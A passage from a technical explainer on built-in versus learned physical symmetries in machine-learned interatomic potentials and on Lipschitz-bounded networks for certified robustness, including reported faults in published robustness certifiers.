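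In a simulation of water that exchanged no heat with its surroundings, the temperature should have stayed near its starting value of 300 kelvin. It rose by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second) with the direct-force network, and about ten times faster with ORB-v2. ORB-v2 was at a disadvantage because it had not trained on this water data, but the direct-force network was also useless for this purpose, because runs of 1,000 picoseconds are common.

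Most simulations use a thermostat, a rule that adjusts the atoms' speeds to hold the temperature steady. Bigi and colleagues found that it hid the problem more than it solved it:

- A gentle thermostat acting on each atom left the water 13 degrees too hot with their own network and 51 degrees too hot with ORB-v2.
- A strong one brought the average to within half a degree but slowed the diffusion of molecules about fivefold. The simulation then needs more steps to explore the same range of arrangements, which cancels the gain in speed.
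- A thermostat that rescales all the speeds together did not slow the molecules. With ORB-v2 the average was right to within about a degree, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold.

The proposed remedy keeps most of the speed. One network outputs both an energy and direct forces. The simulation uses the direct forces at each step and corrects the motion with the gradient forces at every eighth step. If a gradient evaluation takes twice as long as a direct one, the average time per step is 1 + (2 − 1)/8 = 1.125 times the direct time. In practice the slowdown was about 20%, and the results were almost indistinguishable from those with gradient forces throughout. These tests don't guarantee the same agreement in other simulations, since nonconservative forces still drive the atoms between corrections. Having both outputs also saves training time,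 because developers can train the network on direct forces first and then briefly fine-tune its energy output so that the gradient gives the right forces.

### How many examples it takes to learn each law

*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many transformed copies of each structure a network would need to see to learn each symmetry through data augmentation. It assumes that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångström (1 Å is a ten-billionth of a meter), so the copies need to be about that close together.

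| Law | Copies per structure | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts | About 1 million | 100 positions along each side of a repeating cell 10 Å wide |
| Reordering the atoms | 30! ≈ 2.7 × 10³² | Every ordering of 30 neighbors |
| Rotations | About 20,000 | Patches 0.1 Å wide on a sphere of radius 4 Å |
| Inversion (reversing every coordinate) | 2 | The structure and its inverted image |
| Energy conservation | No simple augmentation | The law constrains derivatives of the forces |

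The figure for shifts applies only to crystals, because their structure repeats. A molecule in empty space could be anywhere, so no finite number of copies would cover every position. In line with these estimates, nearly all current potentials have symmetry under shifts and reordering built in, including those their makers call unconstrained. The disagreement is mostly about rotations and energy conservation.

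The figure for rotations is probably too low. It counts the places to which one atom at the edge of the sphere can move, 4π(4)²/(0.1)² ≈ 20,000, but the structure can also turn around the line through that atom. At the same resolution, this multiplies the count by about 250, to some five million, which is more than the figure for shifts. Something else must therefore also make rotations learnable. One candidate, which Bigi and colleagues mention, is that a large dataset already contains similar arrangements of atoms in many orientations.

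Energy conservation is harder to teach because developers can't do it by adding transformed copies of structures to the training data. They could add the Jacobian's asymmetry, λ, to the training loss, but computing the full Jacobian takes about one extra evaluation per coordinate, or three per atom.

### Whether built-in symmetry still pays with more data and computing power

Many machine learning researchers think that built-in knowledge helps when data are scarce, but that a large enough network can learn the same knowledge from a large enough dataset. Three studies tested this for rotations and reached different conclusions.

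Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained two transformers to predict how rigid objects move and collide. One was a standard transformer, and the other was equivariant to shifts, rotations and reflections by construction. With little data, the equivariant one was much more accurate, but this gap closed when the standard one trained for thousands of passes on randomly transformed copies of the data. Even with practically unlimited data, the equivariant transformer had about half the standard one's error when both were trained with the same amount of computation. This held for every amount they tried, over a thousandfold range.

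Half the error is a large advantage because, on their fitted curve, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. However, they counted the arithmetic operations that each network needs in theory. Their equivariant transformer used the hardware less efficiently, and two networks with the same count could differ up to tenfold in actual training time. That difference could offset most of the advantage until someone writes faster code.

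In that experiment the advantage stayed about the same at every budget, but Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found in *Scaling laws and symmetry, evidence from neural force fields* that it grows with the budget. They trained interatomic potentials on 34 million molecules and fitted the error as proportional to C^(−γ), where C is the amount of computation. The exponent γ was 0.14 for a network without built-in rotational symmetry and 0.17, 0.26 and 0.40 for three networks with it (equivariant networks). Ten times the computation cuts the error by 28% when γ is 0.14 and by 60% when it is 0.40. The equivariant networks also improved faster when the researchers measured actual training time.

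Symmetry alone can't explain these numbers, though. All three equivariant networks have rotational symmetry built in, yet their exponents range from 0.17 to 0.40. They differ in how much detail they capture about the arrangement of the atoms. The network with the lowest exponent uses simple vectors as its geometric features, while eSEN, which has the highest, uses features that capture finer angular detail. Adding still finer detail to eSEN raised its exponent further without changing its symmetry. So the study gives good evidence that architecture affects the exponent but weaker evidence that symmetry is the reason.

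The 2026 paper by Bigi and colleagues instead gives evidence for learning from data. Their network, PET, is a transformer that learns rotations from randomly rotated data. On Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for predicting which crystals are stable, PET scored 0.924 on F1, the main measure of classification quality, against 0.925 for eSEN. On SPICE, a standard set of molecules, its energy errors were lower than eSEN's in all seven groups of molecules, and its force errors were lower in five. PET needed three times as many passes through the SPICE data as eSEN, but each pass took less computation, and Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total computation was about equal.

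eSEN is the very network that scaled best for Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, so the two results need reconciling.

| Study | Task | Network without built-in rotation | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brehmer and colleagues | Colliding rigid objects, 400,000 simulated sequences | Standard transformer | One pass for the computing comparison, many for the data comparison |
| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh | Energies and forces of 34 million molecules | Plain message-passing network | One pass, direct forces |
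| Bigi and colleagues, 2026 | Crystal and molecule benchmarks | PET, a specialized transformer with up to 730 million weights | Many passes, gradient forces by the end |

The difference between the networks is a likelier explanation than the number of passes. Augmentation does nothing for a network that sees each example once, but Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also trained for 100 passes on 1% of their data with random rotations, and the exponent of the unconstrained network was still 0.14. They used a basic message-passing network, in which each atom repeatedly collects information from its neighbors, because ordinary transformers had trained unstably for them. PET applies a transformer to each atom's neighborhood, and its developers have refined it over several years. The results also measure different things, since a benchmark compares finished networks at one size and an exponent describes how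 fast a network improves. PET could therefore be level with eSEN today and still fall behind at larger budgets. PET's exponent would be the most useful number to have, but none of these studies measured it.

PET is called unconstrained, but its best results come from forces computed from the gradient of the energy, which conserve energy by construction. Bigi and colleagues found that versions predicting forces directly often did worse in applications, even when their test errors were equal or better. They recommend using direct forces in the first stage of training or in combination with gradient forces.

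A training loss can also teach a symmetry more efficiently than plain augmentation. Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning inter-atomic potentials without explicit equivariance*, trained a transformer so that a small second network could predict the transformer's internal representation of a rotated molecule from the rotation and the representation of the original molecule. After five passes over one million molecules, the transformer's average force error was 255 meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström), compared with 600 for the same transformer with augmentation alone. With four million molecules, the advantage disappeared for energy error but remained for force error. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried a simpler loss that penalized errors on five rotated copies of each molecule. Training took six times as much computation, and the exponent for computation did not change.

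### What exact symmetry costs

Equivariant potentials describe the surroundings of an atom with features of increasing angular order, which work like finer and finer patterns on a sphere. The obvious way to combine these features exactly takes a number of operations that grows as the fifth power of the highest order, and developers have often given this as a reason to drop exact symmetry. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, reply that newer methods do the same calculation exactly with a number of operations that grows as the third power. They see no evidence that the amount of computation forces anyone to give up exact rotational symmetry, although they accept that unconstrained networks may have other advantages, such as being easier to train.

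Equivariant networks can also be limited in what they can represent, because developers often save computation by cutting off the angular order at a low value, often 4 or less. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) show in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* that this can exclude functions that have the right symmetry. They trained equivariant networks on one structure of slightly disordered gold to predict part of its quantum-mechanical description, then tested them on 99 other structures. For components of the target above the cutoff, the networks often did no better on new structures than a prediction of zero. Networks with a high enough cutoff did well, and so did PET, whose smallest version ran 1.7 times faster than an equivariant network of the same size. The failure therefore comes from the cutoff rather than from equivariance, but a higher cutoff takes more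 computation.

### How learned symmetry behaves in use

AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, is the best-known scientific network without built-in rotational symmetry. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found no benefit in an equivariant architecture and used data augmentation instead. The system is very accurate, but it sometimes gets chirality wrong, outputting the mirror image of part of a molecule. This matters because the two mirror-image forms of a drug can have different effects. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson et al., 2024), which introduced the system, reports such errors in 4.4% of cases on a benchmark of small molecules bound to proteins, even though the developers supplied the correct chirality as an input and penalized violations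 when ranking the predictions.

The missing rotational symmetry does not explain these errors. No rotation turns a left hand into a right hand, so a network can treat all orientations alike and still output the wrong hand.

Errors that come from learning rotational symmetry tend to be small. Abbott and colleagues used PET to predict how 7,184 molecules absorb and scatter light (their infrared and Raman spectra). The average score was at least 0.994, where 1 is a perfect match. Orientation mattered most for one molecule, whose Raman score varied from 0.80 to 0.99 as they rotated it. Averaging its predicted spectrum over all orientations did not make it more accurate. The researchers conclude that sensitivity to orientation is a useful warning that the network has probably not learned some of the chemistry well. Larger networks also have smaller errors of this kind, and averaging the predictions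 of N separately trained networks reduces them roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

Small asymmetries matter more when software must classify a structure as symmetric or not. Bigi and colleagues used PET to adjust the atoms of 256,963 crystals until the forces nearly vanished. At the standard tolerance of 0.01 Å, software detected the original symmetry in 70% of the results with gradient forces but only 16% with direct forces. At 0.1 Å the figures were 88% and 81%, so most of the distortions were tiny. Distortions occasionally help. One crystal form of titanium is unstable in such calculations, but its symmetry makes all the forces zero, so an exactly equivariant network leaves the atoms where they are. PET's slight asymmetry moved them toward a more stable arrangement.

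### Fourteen tests on 64 potentials

Hänseroth and Dreßler checked 64 trained potentials against laws that any real energy function obeys, so they needed no quantum-mechanical calculations for comparison. Each of their 14 tests measures a deviation d from the exact law and converts it to a score exp(−d/s), which is 1 for a perfect result. They chose the scale s for each test.

The rotation test compared each model's predictions before and after small clusters of atoms were turned at random. Most potentials with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98, and many scored 1.000. PET, ORB and AllScAIP, which learn the symmetry, scored close to 0. Two versions of EquiformerV2, an equivariant design, were exceptions and scored only 0.05 and 0.02.

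Even a small error can bring the score near 0, because the scale is very strict, at 1 meV for the energy and 1 meV/Å for the forces. If rotating a cluster changes the forces by 5 meV/Å and the energy not at all, the score is e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.007. The conservative water network of Bigi and colleagues simulated water without trouble with an average force error of 19 meV/Å. An orientation error a quarter of that size would be hard to notice in most applications. Rounding also lowers some scores, since most of the potentials ran in 32-bit arithmetic.

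The scale for energy conservation is far more lenient than the one for rotation. One test stretches a bond and compares the predicted force with the slope of the predicted energy, using a scale of 50 meV/Å. No direct-force network scored above 0.21, which corresponds to an average mismatch of at least 78 meV/Å. This is a large error, and it is consistent with the runaway heating in simulations. Within a single design, ORB-v3, direct forces scored 0.21 and gradient forces scored 0.82. A low score for energy conservation is therefore more worrying than a low score for rotation, which should be checked against the deviation in physical units.

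The overall score hides this difference. Hänseroth and Dreßler combine the test scores with a geometric mean, so a single score near zero pulls the overall score far down. The PET-OAM-XL potential gets 0.11, but the ordinary average of its scores is 0.75.

Other tests separate rotations from reflections. Some architectures build in only rotations, and DPA-4-Pro, which scored above 0.98 for rotation, scored 0.04 on a test that depends on mirror symmetry. Some potentials learned inversion symmetry from large-scale training and others did not, even though it should be the easiest symmetry to learn because it needs only two copies of each structure. Averaging the prediction over a structure and its inverted image enforces the symmetry exactly but doubles the computation.

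A potential can pass such tests and still be inaccurate. The Lennard-Jones potential, a simple textbook formula for the energy of atoms, scored 0.99 overall but describes most real materials poorly. But the tests can reveal faults that accuracy figures don't show. Hänseroth and Dreßler fine-tuned a potential on one material by adjusting all its weights, which gave the lowest force error of three fine-tuning methods. Fine-tuning could not break the potential's built-in symmetries or energy conservation, but its overall score fell from 0.91 to 0.04. In a simulation of a related sulfur crystal, the temperature rose to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps, and the run failed at step 140.

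### Choosing between building in and learning

A built-in law must hold exactly for the inputs the network will receive. Falling objects do not behave the same in every orientation, because gravity points down. Brehmer and colleagues could build in rotational symmetry only because they gave the network the direction of gravity as an input and rotated that direction with the scene. Without that input, an equivariant network could not represent falling, and an ordinary network would be the better choice.

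If the law is exact, the most important consideration is whether violations accumulate. An orientation error in a single prediction stays small, and a simulation can keep such errors from building up by giving the atoms a new random orientation at each step. A model that does not conserve energy adds a little heat at every step, and even a strong thermostat does not remove the side effects. Long simulations therefore need gradient forces, or at least regular corrections with them. Direct forces may be good enough for a quick first screening of many candidate materials.

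A network cannot learn some symmetries through data augmentation, and reordering is the clearest case. Building that symmetry in also takes little computation, since a sum over the atoms is enough. For rotations, the choice depends more on the amount of data. An equivariant architecture is safer with a few thousand examples. With millions, a developer should train equivariant and non-equivariant architectures for the same number of hours on the same hardware, because comparing them at equal operation counts or equal passes through the data can favor one side.

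Developers who have a network learn a physical law from data must also check how closely the network follows it. They should measure the violation in physical units, compare it with the network's ordinary error, and repeat the measurement after each round of fine-tuning, since further training can undo what the network learned.

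## Bounding how far an output can move with Lipschitz networks

A Lipschitz network limits how far its output can move when its input changes by a given distance in any direction. This limit applies to camera sensor noise and to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, to change a network's output. A symmetry doesn't cover these changes because it only fixes how a network responds to particular transformations, such as shifts or rotations.

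### The Lipschitz constant and the spectral norm

A function f has the Lipschitz bound K if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. The smallest K that works is the function's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs.

A typical layer computes Wx + b and then applies a function such as ReLU. Adding b shifts every output by the same amount, so in the first step only the matrix W can change the distance between two points. The spectral norm of W, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second has a spectral norm of 2. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

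The constants of successive layers multiply, as in the earlier example of doubling and then tripling a distance. If f has the bound K and g the bound M, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ M‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ MK‖x − x′‖.

Ten layers of norm 2 therefore have a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

The true constant can be much smaller than this product. If the matrix above is followed by one that halves the first coordinate and doubles the second, the two cancel, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the norms is 4. Computing the exact constant of a large network is impractical in general, so designers choose layers for which the product is a good estimate.

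### From the constant to a certified radius

Suppose a classifier's two highest logits are 3.0 and 1.6, a margin of 1.4. If the input moves by a distance d, the list of logits moves by at most Ld, where L is a Lipschitz bound for the whole network. The most efficient way to close the gap is to lower the first logit and raise the second by the same amount s. That moves the list by √(s² + s²) = s√2 and closes the gap by 2s, so a movement of Ld can close the gap by at most Ld√2. The predicted class cannot change while this is less than the margin, which gives the certified radius:

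radius = margin / (L√2).

With L = 1 the radius is 1.4/1.414 ≈ 0.99. With ten layers of norm 2, L is 1,024 and the radius is about 0.001.

A margin is therefore no evidence of robustness unless L is known. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on the same small photograph. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 in the right direction reduced that margin to zero. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on that photograph.

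The certificate takes almost no extra computation, because the network has to compute the logits anyway. Exact verification takes more and can become impractically slow. Randomized smoothing also takes more, because it runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common prediction, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

The usual measure of success is certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. It counts only correct answers because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the network's true robust accuracy, since a prediction may withstand changes that the formula cannot certify, and attacking the network gives an upper bound.

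### Three ways to keep the constant small

Most designs set L = 1 and use orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I. Since ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖², an orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, and its spectral norm is 1. Rotations and reflections are examples.

The simplest way to keep a weight matrix W close to orthogonal is to add a penalty to the training loss, a multiple of ‖WᵀW − I‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty competes with the rest of the loss, so the trained matrices are rarely exactly orthogonal. Small errors multiply across layers. If each of 100 layers has norm 1.01, the bound for the network is about 2.7, and any radius computed with L = 1 is about 2.7 times as large as the formula supports. Developers can instead measure the norms after training and use their product as L, which gives certificates that are valid only for those weights.

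**A map from free parameters.** Training can adjust an unrestricted square matrix θ, from which the network computes an orthogonal one. First subtract the transpose to get A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. Then take the matrix exponential

Q = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Transposing every term gives Qᵀ = exp(−A), so QᵀQ = exp(−A)exp(A) = I, whatever θ was.

For example, let θ have the rows (5, 0.2) and (1.2, −3). Then A has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and Q is a rotation by one radian, with rows of about (0.54, −0.84) and (0.84, 0.54). Q maps the vector (3, 4) to about (−1.75, 4.69), and both have length 5. If training changes θ, the angle may change, but Q is still a rotation.

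The Cayley transform replaces the infinite series with one matrix inverse, Q = (I + A/2)(I − A/2)⁻¹. For the same A it gives the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), a rotation by about 53 degrees. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, point out that the transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix that exactly reverses some vector, such as a half turn in the plane. It can get arbitrarily close to one if the entries of A are large enough. The exponential produces the half turn when the angle is π. Neither map can produce a reflection if the entries of A are real.

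These maps are harder to apply to convolutions. One design computes a shortened version of the exponential series for each input, so it cannot store the finished weights and remains slower after training. Other designs transform the image into frequencies, where a convolution becomes a separate small matrix for each frequency. They then make each matrix orthogonal.

A layer can also have a skip connection, which adds a copy of the layer's input to its output, without stretching distances. Brau and colleagues describe one such layer, which computes x − (2/‖θ‖²)θᵀReLU(θx + b). When x is a single number and θ = 1, this becomes x − 2·ReLU(x + b). Its slope is 1 below −b and −1 above it, so two outputs are never farther apart than their inputs.

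A network can also store an orthogonal matrix W directly and use an optimizer that keeps it orthogonal. An ordinary training step would add a small matrix to W and destroy its orthogonality. This optimizer instead removes the part of the step that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices, turns the rest into a small skew-symmetric matrix A, and replaces W with W·exp(A). W and exp(A) are both orthogonal, so their product is too.

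Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use this method to train networks with up to two billion weights. Computing the exponential exactly at every step would take too long, so for the smallest updates they use only I + A + A²/2. This shortened series stretches some vectors, by at most about 2 parts in 10 million at the update size where they switch to a longer series. These errors can build up over many thousands of steps, so at the end of every epoch (one pass through the data) the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. The guarantee is therefore exact, up to rounding, only just after a correction.

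### Layers that do not waste the allowance

A layer that satisfies the Lipschitz limit can still be a poor choice if it shrinks distances, because later layers with norm 1 cannot restore them and the margins at the output will be small. ReLU shrinks distances whenever it replaces two different negative numbers with zero.

LipNeXt avoids the loss by using the absolute value on some features and leaving the others unchanged. Hu and colleagues prove that, on a single feature map whose edges wrap around, a convolution preserves all distances only if its filter has one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the map and, if the weight is −1, reverses its sign. So instead of ordinary convolution, their network shifts some feature maps by one position to move information across the image, and does the rest of the mixing with orthogonal matrices.

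The choice of layers also affects which functions a network can represent. For functions with a single output, networks that sort small groups of values instead of applying ReLU can approximate any function within the Lipschitz limit, as can ReLU networks with suitable skip connections. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for functions with several outputs, the case that matters for classification. The sorting result also uses a different measure of distance than the certificates do.

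### Why training must also enlarge the margins

Multiplying all the logits by 10 raises a margin of 1.4 to 14 but also multiplies L by 10, so the certified radius stays at 0.99. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) points out that temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant to make a network's predicted probabilities more accurate, cannot improve robustness for the same reason. Increasing the radius requires training the network to have a larger margin relative to L.

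The ordinary training loss does not reliably enlarge the certified radius. In a two-class problem with L = 1, a margin of 1.4 gives the correct class a softmax probability of about 0.80, so widening the margin would still lower the loss substantially. With L = 10 and a margin of 14, the radius is the same, but the probability is above 0.999999 and the loss can hardly fall further. The choice of L therefore matters during training, even though rescaling a finished network changes neither its predictions nor its certified radii. Training with a lower limit on L favors robustness over accuracy.

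Developers therefore use losses that target a particular radius ε. One version penalizes the network whenever its margin is below Lε√2. With L = 1 and ε = 1, the required margin is 1.414, so the example with logits 3.0 and 1.6 is penalized because its margin is only 1.4. GloRo (short for globally robust) adds an extra answer meaning "not certified", whose logit is the runner-up's plus Lε√2. In this example, that logit is 1.6 + 1.414 = 3.014, slightly above the top answer's 3.0. Training the network to choose the correct answer over this extra one also trains it to make the correct answer certifiable at radius ε.

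Chiron and colleagues choose L automatically to make the network's probabilities accurate. After each pass through the data, their program finds the temperature that would best correct those probabilities. It then lowers L if the network is overconfident and raises L if it is underconfident. In their experiments, L settled at the same value from four starting points. People still have to decide how much accuracy to trade for robustness, using a separate setting in the loss.

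More training data also helps. Brau and colleagues cite an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, in which doubling the training set raised certified robust accuracy by about 5%. For this reason, many developers add images from an image generator to their training data.

### How much accuracy can be certified

ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, is a much harder test. Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt with two earlier Lipschitz networks at two radii, measured with pixel values between 0 and 1. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified robust accuracy.

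| Network | Weights | Generated images added | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% / 37.6% | Not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | Not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

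The two LipNeXt results in each row come from separately trained networks, so the 57.0% ordinary accuracy and the 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1 belong to different networks. Training for the larger radius lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 percentage points. Both networks' ordinary accuracies are far below the 82% that the ordinary convolutional network reached in the shift experiments described earlier.

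LipNeXt improved much more at radius 1 than at 36/255, where it leads BRONet trained with generated images by half a point. LipNeXt has over 20 times as many weights but did not use the generated images, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of its design from the effects of size and data. On CIFAR-10, a LipNeXt with 512 million weights, trained with generated images, reached 92.7% ordinary accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255. Its certified accuracy fell to 55.8% at 108/255.

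These radii are small. A 224 by 224 pixel color image has 150,528 values, and the square root of that number is about 388. A change of total length 36/255, spread evenly over the image, therefore alters each value by 36/388 ≈ 0.09 of a brightness level, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Stored images can't represent such a change, because their values are whole levels. If every altered value moves by one level, a change within this radius can affect at most 36² = 1,296 values, less than 1% of the total.

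Radius 1 allows more, such as turning one color value from fully off to fully on. But brightening the whole image by one level, which nobody would notice, is a change of length 388/255 ≈ 1.5 and falls outside the guarantee. Everyday changes are larger. If moving the camera changes a typical value by 10 levels, the length is about 15. The certificates do cover the worst change within the radius, which is often far more damaging than a random change of the same length.

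### Why standard attention has no finite constant

Transformers, the networks behind language models, rely on attention. For each position, attention takes a weighted average of information from all positions, with weights that come from a softmax of products between inputs. These products make it hard to bound how far the output can move, because a change at one position is multiplied by the values at the others.

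For example, suppose the layer has three one-number inputs, h, s and −s, and all of its weight matrices equal 1. The first output is then the average of h, s and −s, weighted by the softmax of h², hs and −hs. At h = 0 the weights are equal and the output is 0. For tiny h, the output is approximately h(1 + 2s²)/3. The stretching factor, (1 + 2s²)/3, is 67 when s = 10 and 6,667 when s = 100. Because s can be arbitrarily large, no finite Lipschitz constant works for every input.

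Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded. Layer normalization, which most transformers use to rescale the numbers at each position, appears to provide this bound, but it can stretch distances enormously when the numbers at a position are almost equal. Designers have tried replacing attention's dot products with distances or measures of angle, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

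Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformers whose whole computation has a finite bound. They made four main changes:

- They removed layer normalization and limited the size of the vectors that represent the input tokens (words or pieces of words).
- They divided the products inside attention by the length d of the vectors, instead of by the usual √d. This keeps the constant at 1 or below when the inputs have unit size, provided the output is also divided by 3.
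- They replaced each skip connection with a weighted average. In a network of N layers, the result is (N − 1)/N times the input plus 1/N times the layer's output, which cannot stretch distances if the layer does not.
- They reduced the norms of the weight matrices to a chosen limit after every training step.

Newhouse and colleagues trained a transformer with 145 million weights and a norm limit of 1. It had a Lipschitz bound of 10 and predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly on internet text, compared with 39.4% for the ordinary network. They had to raise the norm limit to 16 and train on four times as much text to match the ordinary network's accuracy, and the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴.

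A bound of 10²⁶⁴ certifies nothing useful, since even a large margin would give a radius far smaller than any rounding error. The network is probably much less sensitive than the bound allows. Newhouse and colleagues computed the bound by multiplying and adding worst cases layer by layer, and they say it may be very loose. On one large batch of text, the largest value inside this network was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. Small internal values are encouraging, but they do not prove that the true constant is small.

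The weight limits also stabilized the modified transformer's training, which broke down without them. A small transformer trained on Shakespeare did well with a bound below 2, reaching 60% accuracy, so the severe loss on internet text does not occur on every task.

The figure of 10 is not directly comparable with the constants of image networks, because it measures the root mean square change at the position that changes most, rather than the Euclidean length of the whole change. Distance is also a less natural measure for text, because a word cannot change by 1%. Brau and colleagues describe a method for text classifiers that instead limits the response to edits, so its radius is counted in insertions, deletions and replacements.

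### Estimates of the norm that err low

The certificate divides by L, so a program that underestimates L reports a radius that is too large. The power method, the most common way to compute a spectral norm, can err only by underestimating it. The method starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces it with WᵀWv, and reports ‖Wv‖/‖v‖. This ratio is how much W stretches one particular vector, so it cannot exceed the spectral norm, which is the most W can stretch any vector.

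The matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has norm 2. Starting from (1, 1), power iteration estimates this norm as 1.58, then 1.96, then 1.997, but if it starts from (0, 1), it gives 1 at every step. Underestimating the norm by 1% in each of ten layers makes the final radius about 11% too large.

Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix W with WᵀW, which squares the norm each time. It then takes the square root of the sum of the final matrix's squared entries, which is never below that matrix's norm, and undoes the squarings with further square roots. For the same matrix as before, it gives 2.24, then 2.03, then 2.001. A developer can stop after any number of replacements and still have an upper bound on the norm, apart from rounding errors.

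### Faults in a published certifier

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three faults that an attacker could exploit in the published program for GloRo, in addition to the program's use of the power method.

One was a mistake in how the program computed norms when weights were small. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, without trying to make it robust. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel, so the network's outputs stayed the same, but the program now computed a tiny Lipschitz constant. It reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that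 radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

Another mistake made the program certify any input whose logits were all equal, at any radius, even though the margin is zero and the correct radius is therefore zero. Someone with access to the weights could search for an input that made every logit zero and receive a certificate for it. The third fault came from rounding, which made the program compute a Lipschitz constant of zero for networks with extremely small weights.

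Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with tools that check proofs about the code. It uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, so its own calculations have no uncontrolled rounding. On a network trained to be robust, it certified 95.74% of the MNIST test images at radius 0.3, almost as many as the GloRo program's 95.76%. Attacks failed on about 97.5% of the images, so the true share of robust images lies between 95.74% and about 97.5%.

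### Rounding in the certificate and in the network

Attackers can exploit rounding errors in a certificate. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) showed this for simple linear classifiers and several general methods of certifying networks, but not for Lipschitz networks. The attacks moved an input almost exactly to the edge of its certified region, then tried thousands of neighboring values that the computer could represent.

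For linear classifiers trained on MNIST digits, the attack succeeded on up to 23% of the images, partly because of rounding in the measured distance between the original and altered images. When Jin and colleagues required the true distance to lie within the certified radius, the highest success rate was 0.16%. Most of the violations were therefore too small to matter in practice, but a correct certificate should allow none.

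Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not solve the problem, because the size of the error depends on the network and the input. Jin and colleagues built a classifier that they could still attack after subtracting 0.1 from its radius. They instead compute the radius with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range guaranteed to contain the exact value, and report the lower end of the final range. With this change, the attack never succeeded on their randomly generated linear classifiers.

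Correct arithmetic in the certifier is still not enough, because the network also rounds. Murray (2026) observes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that a network running on rounded numbers has no Lipschitz constant. In the common 32-bit format, numbers just above one million are spaced 0.0625 apart. Adding a million to 3.0312 and then subtracting it therefore gives 3, while doing the same to 3.0313 gives 3.0625. This stretches a difference of 0.0001 to 0.0625, a factor of 625, and inputs closer to the rounding threshold give larger factors, with no useful limit.

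Murray used this effect to make the Dafny certifier issue false certificates. He added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and canceled the addition in the output layer. This did not change the Lipschitz constant and barely affected accuracy, which stayed above 98%. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, but for 24 of them Murray found another image within that radius that the running network classified differently. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, about 8% of those issued.

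In networks without such tampering, the same search found no false certificates at the usual radii. Murray found violations in these networks only at radii of about two millionths or less. Rounding is therefore mainly a concern when someone else supplied the weights or the hardware uses very few digits.

Murray's own method keeps the exact-arithmetic constant and calculates separately how far rounding could move the outputs. If E is the total possible effect on the margin, at the original input and at any other input within radius ε, the certificate requires

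margin > Lε√2 + E.

The method uses a tighter constant for each pair of classes in place of L√2. It also checks that no number in the network can grow too large for its number format. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the certifier is written in Python and has not been proved correct.

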